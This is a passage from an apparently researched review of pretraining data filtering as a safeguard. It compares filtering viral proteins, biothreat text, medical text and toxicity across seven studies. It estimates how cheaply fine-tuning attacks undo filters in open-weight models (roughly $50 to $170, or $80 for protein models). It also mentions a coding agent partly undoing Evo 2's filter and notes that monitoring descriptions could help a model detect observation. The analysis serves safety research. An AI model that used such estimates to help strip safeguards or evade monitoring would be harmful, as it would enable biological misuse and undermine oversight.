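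On non-viral proteins, loss never changed by more than 0.008, and the two largest models improved slightly on the third test. Filtering separated viral from non-viral proteins more cleanly than it separated subjects in the text experiments, where removing medicine or CBRN material tended to make models worse at biology.

The effect grew with size because the unfiltered models improved faster. Between the smallest and the largest model, the unfiltered version gained 0.196 on the viral mutation test and the filtered one 0.071. So the filtered models still learned something about viruses as they grew. Their gain was about 36% of the unfiltered models' gain, with an uncertainty range of 13% to 60%. Rathi and Radford saw the same widening gap in medicine.

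Removing viral proteins affected some viruses much more than others. One family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 77.5% of the rise in loss at 3 billion parameters. The unfiltered models predicted this family best, so filtering had the most ability to remove there. At 650 million parameters, filtering raised loss by 0.361 on human-infecting viruses that are not on official lists of dangerous pathogens, but by only 0.070 on most of those that are. A safety filter should have the larger effect on the listed viruses, so the average loss on viral proteins is a poor guide to how much protection this one gave.

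Narrow filters raised viral loss by more than their size would suggest. At 650 million parameters, removing only the human-infecting families raised it by 0.102, while the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences and raised it by 0.161. Loss rose mostly on the families a filter had removed and hardly at all on the viruses left in. These models mostly needed to have seen a family of viruses to predict it well, whereas the tiny model trained on invented drug facts inferred what its filter had removed.

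Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences between models of neighbouring sizes could partly be luck. They also stopped training at 150,000 steps, whereas the original ESM-2 models were trained for 500,000. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when training ended, so longer training would probably have made the filters look more effective.

### The price of recovery

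The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins from the removed data and checked at intervals whether they had caught up with the unfiltered model of the same size. They priced the computation at $4 an hour per Nvidia H100 processor. The paper gives a dollar range only for the largest model, so the other prices below apply the same rate to the paper's compute figures. The last column gives the tokens needed to restore prediction as a share of the 315 billion used in pretraining. All the figures are for models trained with the broadest filter.

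| Parameters | Restoring prediction of viral proteins | Restoring the mutation score | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 | At most 0.04% |
| 150 million | $1.00 to $1.50 | Under $0.50 | 0.08% to 0.12% |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 | 0.29% to 0.33% |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 | 0.25% to 0.42% |

The figures for restoring prediction are for the group of proteins on which the model took longest to recover, mainly proteins from viruses that infect bacteria. At 650 million parameters, prediction recovered sooner for the groups of greater safety concern.

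At the end of fine-tuning, the models still trailed by up to 0.136 on some individual mutation tests. They also got slightly worse at non-viral proteins, though at 650 million parameters their loss rose by at most 0.026, which was tiny compared with the gap they had closed.

Even fine-tuning on harmless data restored some of the lost ability. When the researchers trained the largest filtered model only on non-viral proteins, its viral mutation score rose from 0.141 to 0.214. An unfiltered model given the same training scored 0.091 higher than the filtered one, so the filter still had an effect. In *Deep Ignorance*, however, training on Wikipedia articles restored none of the lost ability. Wikipedia has little to do with pathogens, whereas viral and non-viral proteins obey the same chemistry, and general practice at a task may help a model with the part that a filter removed.

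None of these scores measures the risk that someone causes harm, and Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects a change in such scores to that risk. They did not publish their models or fine-tuning code.

### How a strong safeguard can be cheap to undo

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that an attacker who already had suitable data could undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100. They divide the 17 hours on two processors that O'Brien and colleagues reported among the four attacks on each model, which gives about ten processor-hours, or $50, for one full attack.

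The 17 hours may refer to a single attack, which would raise the estimate from $50 to about $170. More importantly, either price covers only a partial recovery, since the filtered models still knew less than the unfiltered one when the attack ended. Nobody knows how much more training would close the gap, or whether the same papers would be enough to close it. But even at the higher estimate, an attack ten times as long would cost about $1,700.

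This is compatible with the finding that filtering outlasts post-training safeguards by more than a factor of ten, because those safeguards cost almost nothing to remove. If 10,000 steps of fine-tuning cost $50, then 100 steps cost 50 cents. A safeguard that lasts 10,000 steps is a hundred times stronger than one that fails after 100, but removing it costs the attacker only $49.50 more.

A good filter is also cheap to undo, because it removes only a small part of the corpus and an attacker has only that part to put back. Viral proteins made up 0.88% of the sequences. At the prices used above, pretraining the 3-billion-parameter model would cost about $19,000, and restoring its ability to model viral proteins took at most 0.42% of that. If viral proteins are about as long as others, the attack needed less than half as many viral tokens as the unfiltered model saw in pretraining, presumably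 because the filtered model had already learned how proteins work in general. A developer could make the attack more expensive by removing more data, but would then lose the selectivity that makes filtering attractive.

### Does recovery get harder as models grow?

Maiwald and colleagues think the eighty-dollar cost of restoring the lost ability could rise enough to become an obstacle for much larger models. They report that larger models needed a greater share of their pretraining tokens to recover it. Rathi and Radford found the opposite in medicine, where the share shrank as models grew.

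The two groups used different rules to set the amount of pretraining text, which may explain most of this. Rathi and Radford increased the text in proportion to model size, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so their largest model trained on about 30 times as much text as their smallest. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, or about 39,000 per parameter for the smallest model and 105 for the largest.

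Suppose the tokens needed for recovery grow with the number of parameters *N* as *N*ᵃ, and pretraining tokens grow as *N*ᵇ. The share is then proportional to

*N*^(*a* − *b*).

*b* is 1 in the medical experiments and 0 in the protein experiments. If *a* is between 0 and 1, the share falls in the first and rises in the second, so the two groups could be describing the same behaviour.

The protein figures fit this. As model size grew 20-fold, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, the tokens needed for recovery grew two- to fivefold, so *a* is roughly 0.2 to 0.5. If pretraining text had also grown 20-fold, the share would have fallen. This assumes that the number of tokens needed for recovery doesn't depend on the length of pretraining, which is doubtful because the gap that recovery has to close was still widening as training went on.

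The evidence for a rising share is also weaker for the largest models than the paper suggests. The ranges for the two largest models overlap, at 0.29% to 0.33% and 0.25% to 0.42%, because the researchers checked the largest model at only four points during recovery. The rise is clear up to 650 million parameters but unproven beyond that. In Glarou and Jaggi's medical models, the amount of text needed hardly changed with model size, so proteins may behave differently from text.

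The dollar cost of restoring the ability should rise either way, though, because each token costs more to process in a larger model. Extending the protein trend to a model a hundred times larger gives a cost in the tens of thousands of dollars, but this estimate is little better than a guess because it rests on so few models. That cost would deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded group.

### Is data the real obstacle?

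O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the attacker's main obstacle. If they are right, cheap computing matters less. Maiwald and colleagues add that some attackers may lack the skill to fine-tune a language model.

Proteins are a poor test of the argument about data. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding and preparing sequences out of their estimate, reasoning that most of the relevant ones are public. Such ready access to data is unusual in biology. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), which summarises a chapter of the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), describes good datasets as scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. The $80 figure is therefore the cost of restoring the ability when the missing data is free to download. If an attacker had to run laboratory experiments to get the data, the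 cost could be thousands of times higher.

However, the expense of producing data is no obstacle once somebody has published it. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost $50,000 on current hardware. The public archive of protein structures it learned from took about $12 billion of scientific work to produce, and anyone can now use it for free.

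The argument about skill looks weaker, and it continues to weaken. Righetti and colleagues report that an AI engineer with no background in biology, helped by a coding agent, partly undid Evo 2's filter in a weekend. They expect such agents to let more people do this. They think data may remain a strong bottleneck but are unsure, partly because agents could gather information now scattered across the appendices of scientific papers.

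Filtering also has little advantage over other safeguards in the skill an attacker needs. Someone who cannot fine-tune a model cannot remove circuit breaking either, and someone who can fine-tune for 100 steps can do so for 10,000. The safeguards differ more in the data an attacker needs, because in *Deep Ignorance* harmless text was enough to undo circuit breaking but not filtering. The practical advantage of filtering is therefore that the attacker has to find hazardous data, which helps a lot when that data is closely held and very little when it is already public.

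If so, filtering would work best alongside controls on the data itself. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose sorting biological data into five levels by how much it could add to a model's dangerous abilities. The lowest level would cover the vast majority of data and carry no restrictions. For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would run their code inside a secure facility and could take out only results that had passed a check. The rules would apply to newly created data, since nobody can withdraw what is already on the internet. Governments would lift them for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

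Maiwald and colleagues find some support for this in their results, because a model that must be trained on a family of viruses to predict it well can't easily make up for missing data. The proposal depends on this being true more widely. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the most dangerous abilities require laboratory measurements of how changes to a virus affect it, which are far scarcer than sequences. They acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viral variants will thrive, and that they would have to revise the levels if larger models don't need the measurements.

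## Why removing knowledge and removing toxicity gave different results

The protein experiments are the last of seven cases. The table gives the size of the largest model in each, in parameters.

| Case | Change to the data | Largest model | Post-training | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Removed toxic web pages | 1.5 billion | None | Toxic output and recognition of toxicity | Both fell |
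| Harvard group | Added 4chan posts | 1 billion | Steering, SFT or DPO | Toxic output after treatment | Lower with 10% 4chan text than with none |
| Maini and colleagues | Removed all text not rated fully safe | 1.7 billion | Refusal training, then mathematics | Compliance with harmful requests | Slightly higher with filtering alone |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Removed weapons-related text | About 120 billion (OpenAI) | Refusal training (OpenAI) | Hazardous knowledge | Small fall at Anthropic, no clear effect at OpenAI |
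| O'Brien and colleagues | Removed biothreat text | 6.9 billion | Circuit breaking in some versions | Biology scores before and after fine-tuning | Fell, and stayed lower after 10,000 steps |
| Rathi and Radford | Removed medical documents or tokens | 1.8 billion | Chat and refusal training | Medical knowledge, refusals and relearning | Knowledge fell; refusals improved with token removal and worsened with document removal |
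| Maiwald and colleagues | Removed viral proteins | 3 billion | None | Prediction of viral proteins | Fell, but about $80 of computing restored it |

The two groups of results differ less than later papers often imply. Filtering toxic text made models write less abuse, just as filtering biology reduced their knowledge of biology. But models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising it, while models trained on almost no medical text could still recognise it. Filtering also gave lasting protection against fine-tuning in biology, but little or no protection against harmful requests in general.

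The evidence that filtering toxic text makes a model harder to make safe is fairly weak, because the differences in *Safety Pretraining* and in the Harvard group's adversarial tests were small enough that they could be due to chance. The evidence that filtering makes a model worse at recognizing toxic text is stronger, because several experiments found this effect.

### Precise facts and general tendencies

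Maini and colleagues and the Harvard group both suggested that a model has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. To reconcile the conflicting results, O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this applies only to propensities, such as being abusive, trying to comply with a harmful request or following a particular set of principles. A model can do these without precise information. Scientific and engineering facts, however, are precise, and a model learns them from a small subset of its training documents. O'Brien and colleagues therefore expect that removing those documents can provide a robust safeguard.

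The hypothesis combines two properties of hazardous knowledge, precision and rarity, but rarity seems to matter less. Korean made up half the training text in the bilingual experiment, yet the model trained without it learned Korean slowly. Medical words appeared in about 77% of documents, and removing them still worked. Rare material can also be hard to keep out. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from scraps of it in English web pages.

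The effect of filtering may depend more on whether a model can learn the same thing from the remaining data. The protein models give some support for this. At the two largest model sizes, Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering harmed predictions of viral fitness (roughly, how well a mutated protein still does its job) more than predictions of stability (whether it keeps its folded shape). All proteins fold under the same physical rules, so a model can learn much about stability from non-viral ones. Similarly, the invented-drug model inferred harmful answers from harmless facts.

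Abuse is an extreme case of a capability that a model can assemble from the text left after filtering. A corpus without hate speech still contains anger, mockery, the names of social groups and persuasive writing, and a fluent model can combine these into abuse. Hacking probably falls between abuse and virology, since much of it is ordinary programming used to cause harm. That could be one reason Moonshot's filtered model still succeeded at most of its hacking tasks.

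### Complying often and helping little

A small calculation shows why the distinction matters for safety. Let *p* be the chance that a model complies with a harmful request, and *q* the chance that its answer is correct if it does. The chance that it gives harmful help is

*h* = *p* × *q*.

Refusal training lowers *p* and filtering lowers *q*. The table compares an unfiltered model with good refusal training to a filtered model with poor refusal training when each is asked for precise hazardous facts. All the numbers are invented.

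| Model | Stage | Complies (*p*) | Correct if it complies (*q*) | Harmful help (*h*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-trained | Before fine-tuning | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |
| Filtered | Before fine-tuning | 40% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Refusal-trained | After fine-tuning | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| Filtered | After fine-tuning | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the filtered model complies twenty times as often but gives harmful help less often, because it hardly ever knows the answer. It would have to comply with 60% of requests to be as harmful as the other model (0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012). It would look far more dangerous than the other model on a test that counted only compliance, and far safer on a test of biology knowledge.

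Fine-tuning removes nearly all refusals from both models. The refusal-trained model already contains the answers, so its rate of harmful help rises from 1.2% to 57%. The filtered model still has to learn them, and in this example it learns only some of them from a short attack. With enough good data, its *q* would also reach 60%, making the two models equally harmful.

Now suppose the request is for an abusive message about a classmate. Any fluent model can write one, so *q* might be 95% for both models. Before fine-tuning, the refusal-trained model produces the message 1.9% of the time and the filtered model 38% of the time. After fine-tuning, both produce it about 90% of the time. Filtering gives no protection here because writing the message requires none of the facts that the filter removed. Many of the harmful requests in the SafeLM tests were like this.

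A filtered model also loses its protection if the user supplies the missing facts. If a document in the prompt raised *q* from 2% to 50%, the filtered model in the table would give harmful help 20% of the time even before fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues saw a similar effect when they put summaries of biology papers in the prompt. Refusals would help here. A model with both safeguards would start at 2% × 2%, or 0.04%, although the same fine-tuning would still raise it to 9.5%.

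The formula treats an answer as either right or wrong, which probably understates the value of partial ignorance. Suppose a task requires five independent facts. Lowering a model's chance of knowing each fact from 90% to 50% lowers its chance of knowing all five from 59% to 3%. The formula also leaves out the harm a wrong answer can do by misleading someone or including a hazardous detail.

### Behaviour scores and knowledge scores

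The toxicity studies mostly measured behaviour, while the studies of hazardous knowledge mostly measured factual accuracy. In the example's terms, Maini and colleagues measured something close to *p*, and WMDP-Bio measures only *q*. Both sets of studies could therefore have tested the same kind of model, one that complies more often but answers less accurately.

This is probably the most serious alternative to the hypothesis. Rathi and Radford provide the best test of it, because they measured both knowledge and refusals in the same filtered models. Their document-filtered model knew less medicine and also struggled to refuse only medical questions, so removing knowledge can cause the kind of problem that the toxicity papers warned about. Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents did not cause this problem, so it is hard to attribute the different results to the subject of the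 filtered text or to what was measured alone.

Differences in measurement cannot explain all of the evidence on fine-tuning, because filtered biology models scored lower than unfiltered ones on the same knowledge test after the same attack. The effect of filtering also lasted longer than that of circuit breaking on that test. However, nobody knows how the filtered models would have behaved if they had first been trained to refuse.

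When O'Brien and colleagues attacked the *Safety Pretraining* models, they measured willingness and competence with a single score. Separate scores would have tested their hypothesis more directly. The hypothesis predicts that, after fine-tuning, the filtered model will be about as willing to comply as the unfiltered one and will do worse only on requests that need facts that filtering removed.

### Model size and post-training

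Model size can explain at most part of the difference. The *Deep Ignorance* models were about four times as large as any in the toxicity experiments, and filtering has more effect on larger models. But the largest medical models were about the same size as SafeLM, and they still lost a lot of knowledge and, with token removal, refused well.

*Alignment Pretraining* allows a comparison between filtering out a propensity and filtering out knowledge in models of the same size, because its baseline was the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model with a different final stage of training. Its keyword filter removed text about AI, especially about AI systems behaving badly, and flagged a similar share of the pretraining data to the biology filter. The researchers then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in scenarios about AI.

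Before post-training, filtering lowered the share of bad choices from 45% to 31% on one set of questions and from 40% to 22% on another. So filtering can improve a model's propensities, at least when nobody has attacked the model. Guessing would produce 50% bad choices, so ignorance of the subject is unlikely to explain the filtered model's lower rates.

Adding examples of AI systems behaving well, without filtering, lowered the share much further, to 9% on the first set. Combining the examples with filtering lowered it to 4%. This method has no obvious equivalent for facts, because a developer cannot give a model good examples of not knowing something. The closest attempt was the false biology text in *Deep Ignorance*, which tended to raise scores.

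The benefits of the added examples lasted through fine-tuning on harmless data, but they did not stop the models from becoming broadly misaligned after training on narrowly unsafe examples. This fits the idea that further training can easily bring back a propensity. However, it is only indirect evidence about filtering, and choosing between two written actions is very different from acting in the world.

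Differences in post-training also make the results harder to compare. The worry that filtering makes a model harder to make safe comes from experiments that included post-training, but the main biology experiment had no refusal training. Of the studies that filtered knowledge, only the medical one compared refusals in filtered and unfiltered models after identical training, and its results depended on the type of filter.

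### Broad and narrow filters

The *Safety Pretraining* filter was much broader than one aimed at biothreats. The safe-only model may therefore have done badly because its training data lacked ordinary discussion of sensitive subjects, rather than because it lacked examples of abuse.

The follow-up to *Safety Pretraining* shows signs of such a loss. Sam and colleagues found that the model trained only on safe text correctly answered 6.0% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, compared with 12.7% for the model also trained from the start on rewritten versions of the unsafe pages. So the broad filter may have removed many harmless facts. But a model trained on the rewritten pages only in the last 40% of training scored 5.8%, so the difference can't depend only on whether a model was trained on those pages.

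The breadth of filtering does not explain the other toxicity results well. The Harvard group removed nothing, but how well its models recognized toxicity still depended on how much toxic text they were trained on. In the Pretrainer's Guide experiments, the inverse filter removed text but improved recognition, so the kind of text mattered as well as the amount.

### Documents and tokens

All the toxicity filters among the seven cases removed whole documents, whereas the best refusal results came from removing tokens. The type of filter therefore separates the good refusal results from the bad at least as well as the subject of the filtered text does.

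The Reddit experiment on OLMo 1B and *IF-GUIDE* suggest that finer control could also help with toxicity. Both left the toxic words visible to the model, whereas token removal would hide them. Hiding them might not help much, because most abuse is made of familiar words.

The type of filter seems to change the size of the effect on tamper resistance more than its direction, since even document filtering withstood more fine-tuning than RMU.

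The choice of filter also depends partly on the subject. *Position* (2026), which warns that safety methods could become tools for censorship, points out that keyword lists remove specific facts or historical events more easily, while trained classifiers can also remove abstract concepts or viewpoints. Technical facts usually come with technical words, which is why a keyword list could do most of the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Abuse has few distinctive words, and the old list of obscenities did worse than a classifier in the Pretrainer's Guide experiments. Part of the apparent difference between filters may therefore come from the difference between knowledge and propensities.

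### Evidence from 2026

*Alignment Pretraining* mostly supports the distinction. It agrees with the toxicity papers on behaviour, arguing that models benefit from seeing an AI system consider a harmful action and reject it. But it would reserve filtering for technical subjects, and suggests that detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when someone is watching. O'Brien is one of its authors, so the paper develops his earlier view more than it independently supports it.

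Sam and colleagues do not distinguish between removing knowledge and removing toxicity. They describe training only on safe text as equivalent to what O'Brien and colleagues did in *Deep Ignorance*, although that paper's filter targeted one scientific subject and left most abuse and general advice on crime in place. Sam and colleagues' finding that the safe-only model was the least safe before post-training is therefore weak evidence about the effects of removing hazardous biology.

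Some work on medicine suggests that a model may also need to understand knowledge before a developer can suppress it. When Glarou and Jaggi trained models to get worse at predicting medical documents, the models were more resistant to relearning if this training started later in pretraining. They suggest that early in training a model may not yet separate medicine from other subjects well enough for the method to damage only medicine. The Harvard group made nearly the same argument about toxicity. However, the difference between early and late starts shrank as models got larger. At 521 million parameters, models given this training from the beginning were about 85% as resistant as those that started late.

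Whether a model needs bad examples may depend as much on the method as on the subject. Removing a fact doesn't require the model to represent it, whereas steering, preference training and suppression all act on something the model already represents.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) most directly challenges the claim that filtering knowledge builds a durable safeguard. It found that the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model's extra resistance could disappear or even reverse in short fine-tuning runs, without any change in what the models knew at the start. The paper limits this conclusion to its own runs, which lasted 293 updates, compared with about 10,000 in the original attack. On questions held back from training, the filtered model still ended at 54%, against 60% for the unfiltered one, but that gap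 is uncertain because each model had only three runs.

Their more general theoretical point is that a model can contain no information about a set of documents and still learn quickly from them, because its other knowledge may support the same task. This is a problem for any claim that missing facts guarantee slow relearning.

### The missing comparison

None of the seven cases removed toxicity and hazardous knowledge separately from the same corpus. Maini and colleagues removed both, but with one filter and one score. A fair test would train the same model three times, once on the full corpus, once without toxic documents and once without biothreat documents. The two filters would remove similar amounts of text, and all three models would get the same refusal training.

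Researchers could then measure recognition, refusals and correctness separately, including on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They could then fine-tune the models on each kind of removed text and time how long each filtered model takes to catch up with the unfiltered one. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, the model trained without toxic documents should quickly become abusive, while the model trained without biothreat documents should learn the removed material slowly. If both models were poor at refusing but only the second learned slowly, the refusal problem would more likely come from removing whole documents than from their subject.

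This would not be very expensive by the standards of the field, because O'Brien and colleagues have already published the unfiltered and biology-filtered models. The main cost would be pretraining one more model without toxic text. *Alignment Pretraining* puts a run of this size at about 20,000 processor-hours, or about $80,000 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assumed. Another run that removed toxic tokens instead of documents would show whether the good refusal results in medicine depended on the kind of filter or on medicine's distinctive vocabulary.
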